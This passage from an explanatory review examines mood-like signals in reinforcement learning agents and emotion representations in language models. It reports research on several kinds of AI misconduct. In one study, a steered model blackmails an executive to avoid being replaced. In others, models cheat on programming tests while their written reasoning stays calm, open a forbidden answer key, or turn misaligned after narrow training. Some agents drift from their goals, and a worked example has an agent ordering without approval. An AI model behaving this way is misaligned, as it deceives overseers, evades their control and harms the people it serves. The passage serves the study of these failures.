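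The agent also learns only once per episode which setting works. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the agent failed to find the moderate pessimism that would have helped on two walking tasks. It worked better to adjust pessimism after every learning step, using an estimate of how far the learned values are from the true ones.

### Rewards judged against expectations

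Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why people get used to good things and compare what they have with what they want. They gave simulated agents a perceived reward with three parts:

perceived reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Q is the agent's learned value for the action it has just taken, and ρ is its aspiration level, or target reward. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts.

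The agents moved around a 49-square grid looking for food worth 1. The table shows the average total true reward for agents that used only one part of the formula. The researchers searched for the best weights and aspiration level in each world.

| World | True reward only | Expectations only | Aspirations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays in one place | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 |
| Agent moves to a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 |
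| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 |

Aspirations helped because they encouraged exploration. With w₃ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.9, an empty square gives a perceived reward of −0.36. The agent starts with a value of 0 for every square, so it rates unvisited squares above empty ones it has already visited. The agents that used only true rewards explored only through random moves, so the comparison might have been closer if they had been given another incentive to try new squares.

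Combining expectations with aspirations worked best when the food moved, with an average total of 2,846. An agent that has learned to expect food gets a disappointment signal when it finds none, so it lowers its estimate of the square's value more quickly and looks elsewhere.

Dubey and colleagues warn that these distorted rewards can also harm learning. If the aspiration level is too high, every square looks so bad that the agent may settle on a poor policy. If the level is below 0, empty squares look rewarding and the agent may never find the food. When many options were very similar, agents also remained dissatisfied without performing better.

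These agents don't have moods, because the aspiration level applies everywhere but never changes, so it resembles temperament, and each expectation belongs to one action in one state. Expectations also provide negative feedback, because a higher learned value lowers the next perceived reward. Suppose an action always gives a reward of 10, only expectations count, w₂ = 1 and the agent ignores the future. The learned value settles at 5, which is wrong because the actual reward is 10, but stable because the perceived reward is then also 10 − 5 = 5.

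### The missing positive feedback

None of these systems has the positive feedback in Eldar and Niv's model. The table compares the shared signals with that model.

| Signal | What feeds it | Carries over between tasks? | Effect of a good run on the next perceived reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Rewards or prediction errors | Yes | Smaller |
| GRPO's average and standard deviation | Rewards for one problem | No | None |
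| Adjustable optimism | Change in total reward | Between episodes of one task | None; learned values may go up or down |
| Eldar and Niv's mood signal | Prediction errors | Yes | Larger |

Chelu and Precup's agents may be the most closely related, but their momentum acts on the policy's updates, as does the momentum in the Integrated Advantage model.

Engineers have good reasons to prefer negative feedback. Designers usually add a shared signal to make learning more stable, and subtracting an average does this without the cycles that a mood bias causes above a certain threshold. An engineer who knows that an agent's rewards rise and fall together can often build that connection directly into the agent's learned values.

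### Seven disorder-like settings

An agent can behave as if it had a mood disorder without having a mood signal. Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, produced seven patterns of behaviour, each named after a disorder, by changing one part of an agent's training at a time. Six of the changes were to the rewards, and the seventh lowered the discount factor γ, so the agent gave less weight to future rewards.

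The agents used PPO, a common actor-critic method, in small grid worlds with hazards such as lava. Their critics also received six appraisals, including how many of the known threats were out of view. The table shows how an ordinary agent and one with the strongest setting behaved. All measures are proportions except distance, which is in squares.

| Setting | Change in training | Measure | Ordinary agent | Strongest setting |
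|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Penalty for having threats in view | Choosing the risky but valuable goal | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Mania | Penalty for having threats out of view | Death rate | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Compulsive checking | Bonus for returning to a checkpoint, halved each time | Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Depression | Cost of moving forward | Share of actions that are forward moves | 0.81 | 0.00 |
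| Impulsivity | Lower γ | Choosing the nearer, smaller reward | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Addiction | Repeated bonus on a "drug" square | Time on that square | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Shock on the short route to the goal | Distance from the shock | 2.20 | 5.76 |

Prasad carried out 1,375 training runs, usually ten for each setting and strength. Four kinds of control agent had no disorder setting: ordinary PPO, PPO with random numbers in place of the appraisals, PPO with a bonus for curiosity, and PPO with the appraisals but unaltered rewards. None showed the same patterns as the agents with disorder settings, although the agent with the curiosity bonus reached the goal only 6% of the time in one lava world because it explored too recklessly.

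The anxiety result also depended on when the penalty arrived. With the normal penalty, agents always avoided the risky route. When Prasad shuffled the penalties so that they no longer matched the threats in view, agents avoided it at most 20% of the time, even though the penalties were just as large and frequent.

#### What the death rate means

The rise in the death rate from 0 to 0.70 comes from one world, LavaGap, where the rate was 0, 0, 0.26 and 0.70 at the four strengths of the mania setting. The rate reached 1.00 in two other worlds and stayed at 0 in a fourth.

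Prasad describes the setting as a model of sensitivity to reward, but it works by penalizing safety. Death ends both the episode and the penalties, so some agents may have died because a shorter life brought a smaller total penalty. This is a version of the maze problem, in which changing the reward for each step changes the best time to finish.

It is also unclear which runs Prasad included. Prasad says the analysis of symptoms included only runs in which the agent reached the goal in at least half of its episodes. Agents that died in 70% of episodes, or never moved forward, cannot have met this requirement.

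The mania and anxiety settings penalise opposite ends of the same appraisal, so some opposition in the agents' behaviour is to be expected. Prasad nevertheless finds it striking that the two ended up as opposites on a map of that behaviour. The map's axes are pursuit of reward and avoidance of threats, with anxiety at (0, 1) and mania at (1, −0.2). Mania therefore differs from normal behaviour mainly in its pursuit of reward, so it isn't really a mirror image of anxiety.

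Two of the patterns also appeared in a three-dimensional world, where agents saw only images and had no appraisals. The penalty for moving reduced forward moves from 73% of actions to almost none, and the drug bonus led agents to spend about 74% of their time at the drug. The anxiety setting had no effect there because ordinary agents already avoided the threats completely.

Prasad produced these behaviours by altering rewards or discounting in small simulated worlds, and fixed the strength of each setting in advance. An agent's successes and failures could not change that strength, so the experiments don't test a mood feedback loop. Testing the loop would require a setting whose strength follows a running average of the agent's own prediction errors.

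#### Which behaviours persisted

The experiments are more informative about what happens after someone repairs an agent's rewards. Prasad took agents with the strongest settings, removed those settings and continued training, with five runs for each disorder. Deaths from mania, compulsive checking and drug use all fell to zero. In one example where the settings stayed in place, the agents still died in 53% of episodes.

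The other four patterns persisted to some extent. Agents with the anxiety setting had completely stopped choosing the risky goal, and after the repair they chose it only 20% of the time on average. The size of the uncertainty suggests that one of the five runs recovered fully and the other four not at all. The result for post-traumatic stress was the same. In the depression runs, forward moves recovered to only 20% of actions, and the impulsive agents never went back to choosing the larger, more distant reward.

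This is the hot stove effect again, because an agent that always takes the safe route never discovers that the penalty has gone. But an agent that keeps visiting the drug square immediately finds out that the bonus has gone.

Prasad first tried to help the anxious agents by adding a reward for reaching the feared route, but they never went there to collect it. He then succeeded by adding a penalty to the safe route that gradually faded to zero. Even after the penalty had gone, anxious agents chose the feared route 93% of the time, and those with the post-traumatic stress setting chose it 90% of the time. The same approach could help a purchasing agent that had rejected a good supplier during a bad mood. After setting f to 1, an engineer could temporarily make the agent's usual supplier more expensive so that the agent would try the rejected one again.

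## Emotion representations in language models

Developers don't normally build mood signals into language models, but a model could learn something similar from human writing. An angry customer writes a different email from a satisfied one, so representing anger can help a model predict text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found many such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, and showed that they affect its behaviour. Whether any of them works like a mood depends largely on how long it lasts.

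### Finding the emotion vectors

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average across emotions, which left a direction for each one, called an emotion vector. They also removed the main patterns that appear in emotionally neutral text.

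The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. If a user mentions taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the stated dose rises to dangerous levels, according to Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026).

The main axis along which the vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports a similar arrangement in three more. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this arrangement surprising, because a much simpler program that compares the meanings of words might produce it too. The replications therefore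 show that several models represent how emotions relate to each other, but not that these models have moods.

### What steering does

Researchers use steering to test whether a vector affects behaviour, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while the model is running. If the behaviour changes, the vector can help cause it.

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested the model's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. They gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally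 rated one from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

This experiment shows that an emotion attached to one option can change that option's appeal. A mood should also affect options unrelated to its cause, which the experiment did not test.

In the next test, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned from a company's emails that another AI was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, give the rate with "desperate" steering as 72%. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, give the same figure but describe the steering as a combination of more "desperate" and less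 "calm".

Steering toward desperation also increased reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Jhaveri and colleagues report that it raised the rate of cheating from 5% to 70% on programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly but could pass by exploiting the tests. In some cases, the model's written reasoning remained calm and methodical while it cheated, so a reader would have had no warning. Steering with "loving" increased sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

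A single mood number could not reproduce these effects if a higher number always meant better behaviour. Steering with either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Moderate "angry" steering made it more common, but strong "angry" steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

It is also unclear how widely the results apply. Jhaveri and colleagues steered Google's Gemma 3 27B with a desperation vector, and its rate of misbehaviour fell slightly, from 45% to 41%. A random vector of the same size had almost the same effect. However, their steering was weak, and a stronger vector might have worked.

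### A state of the model or of the text?

Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that persistent neural activity encodes an emotional state in Claude. The emotion vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text Claude is reading or about to write. When Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily track the character's emotions.

Earlier text can still affect how the model processes later text. In one test, a user said that married life had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. Activations in the model's later layers differed between the two versions even during the description of the party. The difference in the "happy" vector's activation was especially large just before the model replied.

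In one task, the model had to write a function that would sum a list of numbers faster than was possible. Activation of the "desperate" vector started low, rose with each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. It subsided once the cheating solution passed the tests.

A desperation signal that grows with repeated failures could come from a running average of bad outcomes, but a language model can produce the same pattern without one. A mood signal stores only the average, so it can persist after any record of the events that caused it is gone. A language model can instead recompute how desperate the situation is from all the failures in the conversation. If it does, its "desperation" would disappear if that text were removed.

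#### Traces outside the text

Some of what persists is not in the visible text. To save time, a language model stores part of its calculations for each token in a KV cache and reuses them when it produces later tokens. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether an emotional state could leave a trace in this cache.

The researchers had models write about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They ran the finished text through the model again and steered it towards a positive or negative state only during the passages about one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The text was the same in every condition, but the more positive the steering had been, the more the model favoured the steered zone. The effect was robust in five of the seven models.

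This resembles the citalopram study, in which people later preferred images they had seen in a better mood. In both cases, a temporary state changed the appeal of something encountered during it. But the researchers imposed the model's state, whereas a mood signal would arise from the model's own successes and failures. The effect was also about as large when the passages described another person's visit. It therefore seems attached to the zone, which makes it more like an altered learned value than a mood.

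#### Frustration in Gemma

Ordinary conversation can also produce a lasting change. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models impossible number puzzles and rejected every answer. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Over eight turns, Gemma 3 27B's average rating rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached a high level of frustration, compared with less than 1% for the tested models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

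How long the frustration lasts seems to depend on what comes next. When Soligo and colleagues made models continue a very distressed reply from partway through, no model consistently recovered. But Jhaveri and colleagues found that Gemma's frustration fell almost to zero when the user then sent a neutral message. Both results make sense if the model mainly continues the tone of the text it is responding to or completing.

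One measure did stay high after the neutral message. Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about its emotions were still more negative than in a comparison conversation. But the earlier rejections were still in its context when it answered, so it may have inferred that someone in its position ought to feel bad.

### Comparing these states with a mood signal

Jhaveri and colleagues also tested whether frustration affected other behaviour. After seven rejections, Gemma misbehaved in 65% of cases, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from opening an answer key it had been told not to read. The internal frustration and desperation measures predicted misbehaviour, but the frustration visible in the replies did not.

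However, the rejections did not make Gemma worse at correcting errors in arithmetic. A mood signal can spread to any later task, but this effect was strongest where the model had a way to escape its difficulties. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) finds that earlier behaviour in a conversation carries over into later behaviour, most strongly for refusals and less for sycophancy. This carryover may be closer to a habit than a mood, because it makes a particular behaviour more likely to recur.

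#### Expectations

A mood signal should respond more to unexpected failures than to expected ones. Gemma's frustration may fit this pattern. Four rejections of its answers to ordinary requests raised its frustration by 4.25 points, whereas seven rejections on impossible puzzles raised it by only 2.75. But the puzzles frustrated it even without rejections, averaging 3.08 in the comparison conversations, and its final frustration was higher on the puzzles (5.83) than on the requests (4.58). The experiment did not measure what the model expected, so the difference between the two increases could have nothing to do with surprise.

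In *The Value Axis* (2026), Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey found a signal that seems closer to a learned value. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, read conversations in which an assistant tried to discover a hidden rule from feedback of +1 or −1, and compared the model's activations before and after the assistant satisfied the rule. The resulting direction in activation space also tracked the model's confidence in mathematics and programming. Steering towards low value made the model doubt itself and change its approach, while steering towards high value made it persist.

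This signal estimates how likely the current approach is to succeed, so it corresponds to V(s), not to a mood. A running average of unexpected changes in this estimate would be a mood signal, but the experiments did not include a test for one.

The value axis can nevertheless cause spillover, in which a preference learned in one task changes behaviour in an unrelated one. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". When asked to use that word in variable names, these copies wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as if they were more confident. Untrained words had no such effect, and words the model had learned to avoid had the opposite effect.

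#### Feedback into learning

In Eldar and Niv's model, mood changes perceived reward and therefore what the agent learns. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) finds no evidence that the emotion-like states in language models have this effect. During training, the reward usually comes from outside the network and changes the weights directly. If a checker awards 1 for a correct answer, the answer earns 1 however active the "desperate" vector was.

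A state could still affect training indirectly by changing what the model does. Suppose repeated failure puts a model in a desperate state that leads it to cheat, and the checker gives it a reward of 1. Training will then make cheating more likely, even though the state didn't distort the reward. If a model grades its own answers, its state could also change the rewards. Neither effect requires a mood signal that lasts longer than one attempt.

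A language model can learn from feedback within a conversation without any change to its weights, and a mood bias might appear in this learning. A simple test would be to repeat the wheel-of-fortune experiment on a language model, with paper suppliers in place of the slot machines.

#### Adding a mood deliberately

An engineer can also give a language model a more persistent state by storing it outside the network. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent whose emotional state carries over from one turn to the next. After hostile messages, the state recovered gradually, and its path depended on earlier events. A version that recalculated its emotion from scratch at each turn showed neither effect. The design shows that a simple mechanism is enough to give a language model agent a lasting emotional state. This state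 would be a mood signal if prediction errors updated it.

### Is "emotion" the right word?

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour much as human emotions do. The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross object that even this term goes too far. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude merely represents the concept of fear, which affects its output as any other part of the context would.

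Their objection fits the finding that the vectors mostly follow the text, but their further claim that the model has no sustained change in how it weighs new information is less certain. A language model computes its attention from its activations, so an emotion vector could change what it attends to. Berg and Kaiser's hidden traces also affected choices after the steering had stopped.

Williams argues more narrowly that the evidence shows internal states that influence behaviour, but that these could be beliefs about emotions or part of playing a character. Claude uses the same emotion vectors for itself, for users and for fictional people, so an active "sad" vector doesn't by itself show whose sadness the model is representing. Williams also points out that the main studies did not test whether these states bias attention, memory, judgements of ambiguous situations or sensitivity to losses,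 as moods do in people and animals.

How long a state lasts matters more for predicting a model's behaviour than the word used to describe it. The evidence gives no reason to expect that a model described as "desperate" will remain so in its next conversation, though a developer who reads that description might expect it to.

### Emergent misalignment

Training can change a model's behaviour broadly and for much longer. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. The model then sometimes behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

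The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write insecure code, as well as how to write it.

Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers traced much of the effect to internal features associated with bad characters, especially a "toxic persona" feature. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's good behaviour.

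Reward hacking can have similar consequences. As Jhaveri and colleagues recount, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to cheat in training also became more willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable prevented this wider change, even when they still learned to cheat. This is probably because cheating no longer implied a bad character.

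Reward may also act on a general sense of success and failure. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained models in a maze where emotionally neutral emoji brought rewards or penalties. The activations for rewarded and penalized moves pointed in nearly opposite directions. Steering with the penalty direction made models more negative, less confident and more likely to refuse requests outside the maze. It had the same effects on models that had never seen the maze, so training had used a direction that already existed. This could help explain why narrow training sometimes has broad effects, but the experiment did not produce emergent misalignment.

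#### Wide reach, different dynamics

Like a mood signal, an internal trait such as the toxic persona can influence many unrelated decisions at once. But it doesn't rise after good surprises, fall after bad ones, or fade when the surprises stop. It comes from changes to the weights and remains until further training changes them again, so it is closer to human temperament than to mood.

Ordinary training can also change the emotions a model represents and expresses. Anthropic reports that the later stages of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training made the "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" ones less active. Soligo and colleagues reduced the share of Gemma's replies that were highly frustrated from 35% to 0.3% by training it on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers.

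| | Mood signal | Emotion-like state in a conversation | Trait in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes it | Prediction errors | The text and the model's reading of it | Training |
| How long it lasts | Until it fades or new errors reverse it | At most as long as the conversation or its saved record | Until further training |
| How it can affect learning | By changing perceived reward | By changing what the model does during training | By changing what the model does in later training |

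An engineer can often tell the last two apart by starting a new conversation. Suppose a language model that buys paper starts breaking the company's rules after a supplier rejects seven offers in a row. If a fresh copy with the same weights and no record of the rejections follows the rules, the cause was probably the conversation; if it also breaks them, the cause may be in the weights. The engineer should first delete any notes the agent has saved, because an agent that reads "the supplier rejects everything" at the start of each day could recreate yesterday's state without having a mood signal.

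## When unstable values become unstable goals

If a mood signal makes the purchasing agent overvalue a supplier, the company loses some money. If the agent starts breaking company rules to buy from that supplier, it has changed what it puts first. The worry that moods could cause this more serious fault depends on five claims:

1. The agent carries a mood signal from one situation to another.
2. The signal changes what the agent learns or wants, and not only how hard it works or how much it explores.
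3. The effect is strong enough, or lasts long enough, to distort the agent's values.
4. The distortion changes the order of the agent's priorities, and not just their scale.
5. Nothing corrects the distortion before it matters.

The argument fails if any of these is false, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Carrying a mood from one situation to the next

An agent with a built-in mood signal carries it from task to task by design. Language models are harder to judge, because their emotion-like states mostly follow the text they are processing. Developers also usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it. A frozen model can't learn from distorted rewards the way Eldar and Niv's model does, so good or bad luck in earlier sessions should not affect it.

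But a frozen model can still save notes, and those notes can affect unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 105 professional tasks along with memories of a user's private habits. For example, a model with a memory that the user liked to skim novels might choose a "quick" check of the data before merging a large product catalogue, when the job called for a "comprehensive" one. Depending on the model, such memories shifted 38% to 83% of the critical settings towards a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

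These are worst cases, because the researchers revised each scenario over four attempts to make the effect as large as possible. When they swapped in memories written for other scenarios, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

Irrelevant memories can also change how a model reasons. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found medium to large shifts in four models. For example, a model might stop weighing legal risks in a workplace dispute and offer emotional support instead, just because it has a note that the user has a low income. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate memories and then restored the original description. One model's answers then differed more in meaning from its original answers than they had right after the edit. The memories may have preserved the effect of the edit, but restoring the description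 could also have changed the answers.

These memories are not mood signals, because they don't sum up good and bad surprises. But notes about a bad week could affect unrelated work in the same way.

### Changing what the agent wants

A mood can change an agent's behaviour without changing its values. Many agents choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the option's learned value and β sets how strongly the agent favours the best one. If suppliers A and B have values of 5 and 4 and β = 1, the agent picks A 73% of the time. If a bad mood lowers β to 0.2, it picks A only 55% of the time. The agent now looks almost indifferent, but it still ranks A above B, and its old behaviour returns once β is back at 1.

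Eldar and Niv checked whether such a change could explain their wheel-of-fortune results. They estimated β for each person before and after the wheel, and when they allowed for the difference, the wheel still affected later choices and the brain's response to rewards. They also compared models of people's choices and reported feelings. In the best model for people with unstable moods, mood altered perceived reward. Adding this effect did not improve the model for people with stable moods, although outcomes still affected their mood.

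So some people seem to meet this condition and others don't. In an artificial agent, it depends on where the engineer connects the signal.

### Strong enough, for long enough

Above a certain mood bias, learned values can keep swinging without any further luck. Below that level, a mood changes them substantially only if it lasts. With a learning rate of 0.1, a learned value takes about seven rewards to move halfway towards an inflated level, so a mood that fades after two or three rewards barely changes it. A brief mood can still have lasting effects if the agent makes a one-off decision during it, such as signing a long contract.

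Training might weaken a harmful mood bias before anyone uses the agent. If the bias reduces the agent's reward and training can adjust it, training should push f towards 1. But training can't adjust a bias that an engineer has fixed by hand. Training will also preserve a bias that increases reward, as one would in an orchard where all the trees improve together. An agent trained there and then used among unrelated suppliers would still have the bias.

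### When a mood changes priorities

Multiplying all rewards by the same factor doesn't change their order, but it can make the agent choose the higher-valued option more often. If a good mood inflates the values of A and B by 30%, an agent with β = 1 picks A 79% of the time instead of 73%.

The agent's ranking of its options can change if mood affects only some of the things it weighs. Suppose the company charges the purchasing agent a penalty of 11 for any order placed without a manager's approval. A separate program applies the penalty, so mood doesn't affect it. One evening the manager has gone home, and the agent must either order without approval or wait. The order is worth 10, so the agent should wait. But with f = 1.2 and a mood of +0.8, the gain of 10 registers as about 11.6, and the agent places the order despite the penalty. It would do the same in any mood above about 0.52.

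An agent that relies on its learned value of an order rather than its current mood makes this mistake only if the mood lasts longer. The unexpected gift worth 10, described earlier as a way to manipulate the agent, would produce a mood that lasts just long enough. With both learning rates at 0.1, the learned value of an order passes 11 after about ten more orders and stays above it until about the twentieth. By then the agent's mood has fallen to about 0.3, which is too low to inflate a gain of 10 past 11, but the agent would still skip approval because of the value it learned earlier.

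The result also depends on how mood acts and whether it affects the penalty. Every row of the table uses a mood of +0.8. In the additive rows, mood can add at most 2, so a mood of +0.8 adds 1.6.

| Effect of mood | Perceived gain | Perceived penalty | Total | Agent orders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −11 | −1 | No |
| Multiplies the gain only | 11.57 | −11 | +0.57 | Yes |
| Multiplies the gain and the penalty | 11.57 | −12.73 | −1.16 | No |
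| Adds to the gain only | 11.6 | −11 | +0.6 | Yes |
| Adds to the gain and the penalty | 11.6 | −9.4 | +2.2 | Yes |

If mood multiplies both the gain and the penalty, they grow together and the agent keeps its priorities. Adding mood to both protects those priorities less, because a good mood then makes gains look larger and losses look smaller.

An additive mood can also change priorities when there are no penalties. Three small orders worth 4 each total 12, which is less than one large order worth 13. If a good mood adds 1 to the value of every order, the small orders total 15 and the large order is worth 14, so the agent prefers the small orders.

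People's moods may act unevenly too, as they did on gains and losses in the quiz experiment by Vinckier and colleagues.

### Is this a change of goal?

Whether the agent that skips approval has a new goal depends on what a goal is. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that everything people mean by goals can be understood as maximising the expected total of a reward. On this view, the agent still has the goal it was given. Its error is one of competence, because it estimates the reward for skipping approval as +0.57 when the true reward is −1.

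*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions under which Sutton's proposal holds. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward can represent only goals that are comparable on one scale. A company that wants its agent never to order without approval, whatever the benefit, may not have a goal of this kind. Because the company set a penalty of 11 for breaking the rule, the expected benefit of an order could outweigh it, and an agent in a good enough mood was willing to accept the penalty.

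The other answer is that an agent's goals are whatever it has learned to want. In *Valence & Normativity*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes people's goals from their innate drives, such as the drive to eat when hungry. The drives correspond roughly to a reward function. A goal such as getting out of debt is built from concepts a person learns, and each concept acquires a valence, which makes plans involving it more or less appealing. Byrnes expects an AI that worked like a brain to want things in the same way.

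Alex Turner makes a related argument about deep reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner holds that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought during training, but that the trained agent will not come to value reward above everything else. If so, an agent that has learned to value an order more than approval is not mistaken about its goal, because it now wants the order more.

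The two views predict different responses to correction. Suppose an engineer shows the agent accurate records of what its orders were worth. If the agent is still pursuing the original reward, it should go back to waiting for approval, but if it has come to want the orders themselves, it may ignore the records. This test works only if the agent can understand the records. For a simple agent that stores only learned values, the two views differ mainly in what to call the fault.

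Sutton's view fits an agent best while it is still training, because true rewards keep correcting its values. Once training stops, its learned values continue to guide its choices whether or not they match the reward function. Byrnes's view therefore seems to better describe how an agent behaves after training.

### Why people mostly keep their aims

A week of low mood rarely makes someone abandon a career or stop caring about their children. This is probably the best everyday evidence that unstable moods don't have to produce unstable goals.

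Byrnes offers one possible explanation, that people also have preferences about their own wants. A smoker trying to quit may badly want a cigarette and also dislike wanting it. They may give in if they think about the taste, but resist if they think about the kind of person they want to be. A mood that makes cigarettes more attractive for an afternoon may therefore lead them to smoke one, but it doesn't erase their aim of quitting.

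This protection has limits. Byrnes notes that people's stated values can have little influence on what they do. He also argues that starting to like a certain way of thinking changes how someone reflects afterwards, so their conclusions may depend on the path they took. A temporary mood could then have a lasting effect if it came at the right moment. For example, someone who decided during a good month to trust their intuition more might make different decisions for years.

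A textbook reinforcement learning agent lacks this protection because it has no preferences about its own values. It can correct itself only through further rewards, which it may never collect if it has started to avoid an option. A language agent is better off because its instructions usually remain in its context and it can compare each plan with them.

Another program can also make the comparison. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal, and proposes training a supervising agent to correct it. But supervision can go wrong in the same way. In the paper's example, a program that checks answers rejects good ones because it puts its own goal of accepting only answers beyond doubt ahead of finishing the task.

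### Goal drift in language agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well language agents keep to their instructions over long tasks by having four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. Each model received a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, then read news and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit. None of these messages directly told it to change its goal. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget that the agent put into stocks that suited its original goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

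When the instructions only stated the goal, models told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Drift was much lower when the models were told to pursue only their assigned goal and ignore the other.

In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, although it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. Failing to sell was more common than buying wrongly in all four models.

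To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then filled the earlier part of the conversation with one repeated token. This produced little drift in most cases, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. Replacing the model's earlier replies with nonsense produced more drift. This suggests that models copy patterns in their own past behaviour, but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

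Newer models drift less under this kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with 2025 models and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any of them. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests. In one test, many of the others identified the correct goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

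A model's existing values can also determine which instructions it drops. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule and added code comments arguing against it. When the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini broke it more and more often, and in every run by the ninth of 12 tasks. When the rule favoured security, the model kept to it. A single mood number would not by itself explain this difference.

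Recent agents show little drift in ordinary work. For *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built computer games in runs that lasted hours and took around a thousand model calls. A language model reviewed samples of their work and judged that 96% to 100% of the actions still served the task. GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely near the end of the largest projects (91% of actions, down from 100%), but every action sampled there still served the goal. No one tried to turn these agents towards a competing goal, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to pressure.

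A change of plan can look like a change of goal, and researchers have no agreed way to tell them apart. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that the proposed measures are still at an early stage. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent that has lost its goal from one that has kept the goal but attached it to the wrong object. A purchasing agent might forget that it is supposed to save money, or remember but negotiate with the wrong supplier. A mood signal would cause a different fault, in which the agent remembers every goal correctly but gives one too much weight.

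None of these experiments traces drift to a mood signal. Some of the pressure in the trading test was bad news about the fund, which might lower an agent's mood, but the same messages contained arguments for the competing goal. A better test would keep every message the same and randomize the results of an unrelated account. If those results changed how closely the agent followed its goal, mood would be a plausible cause.

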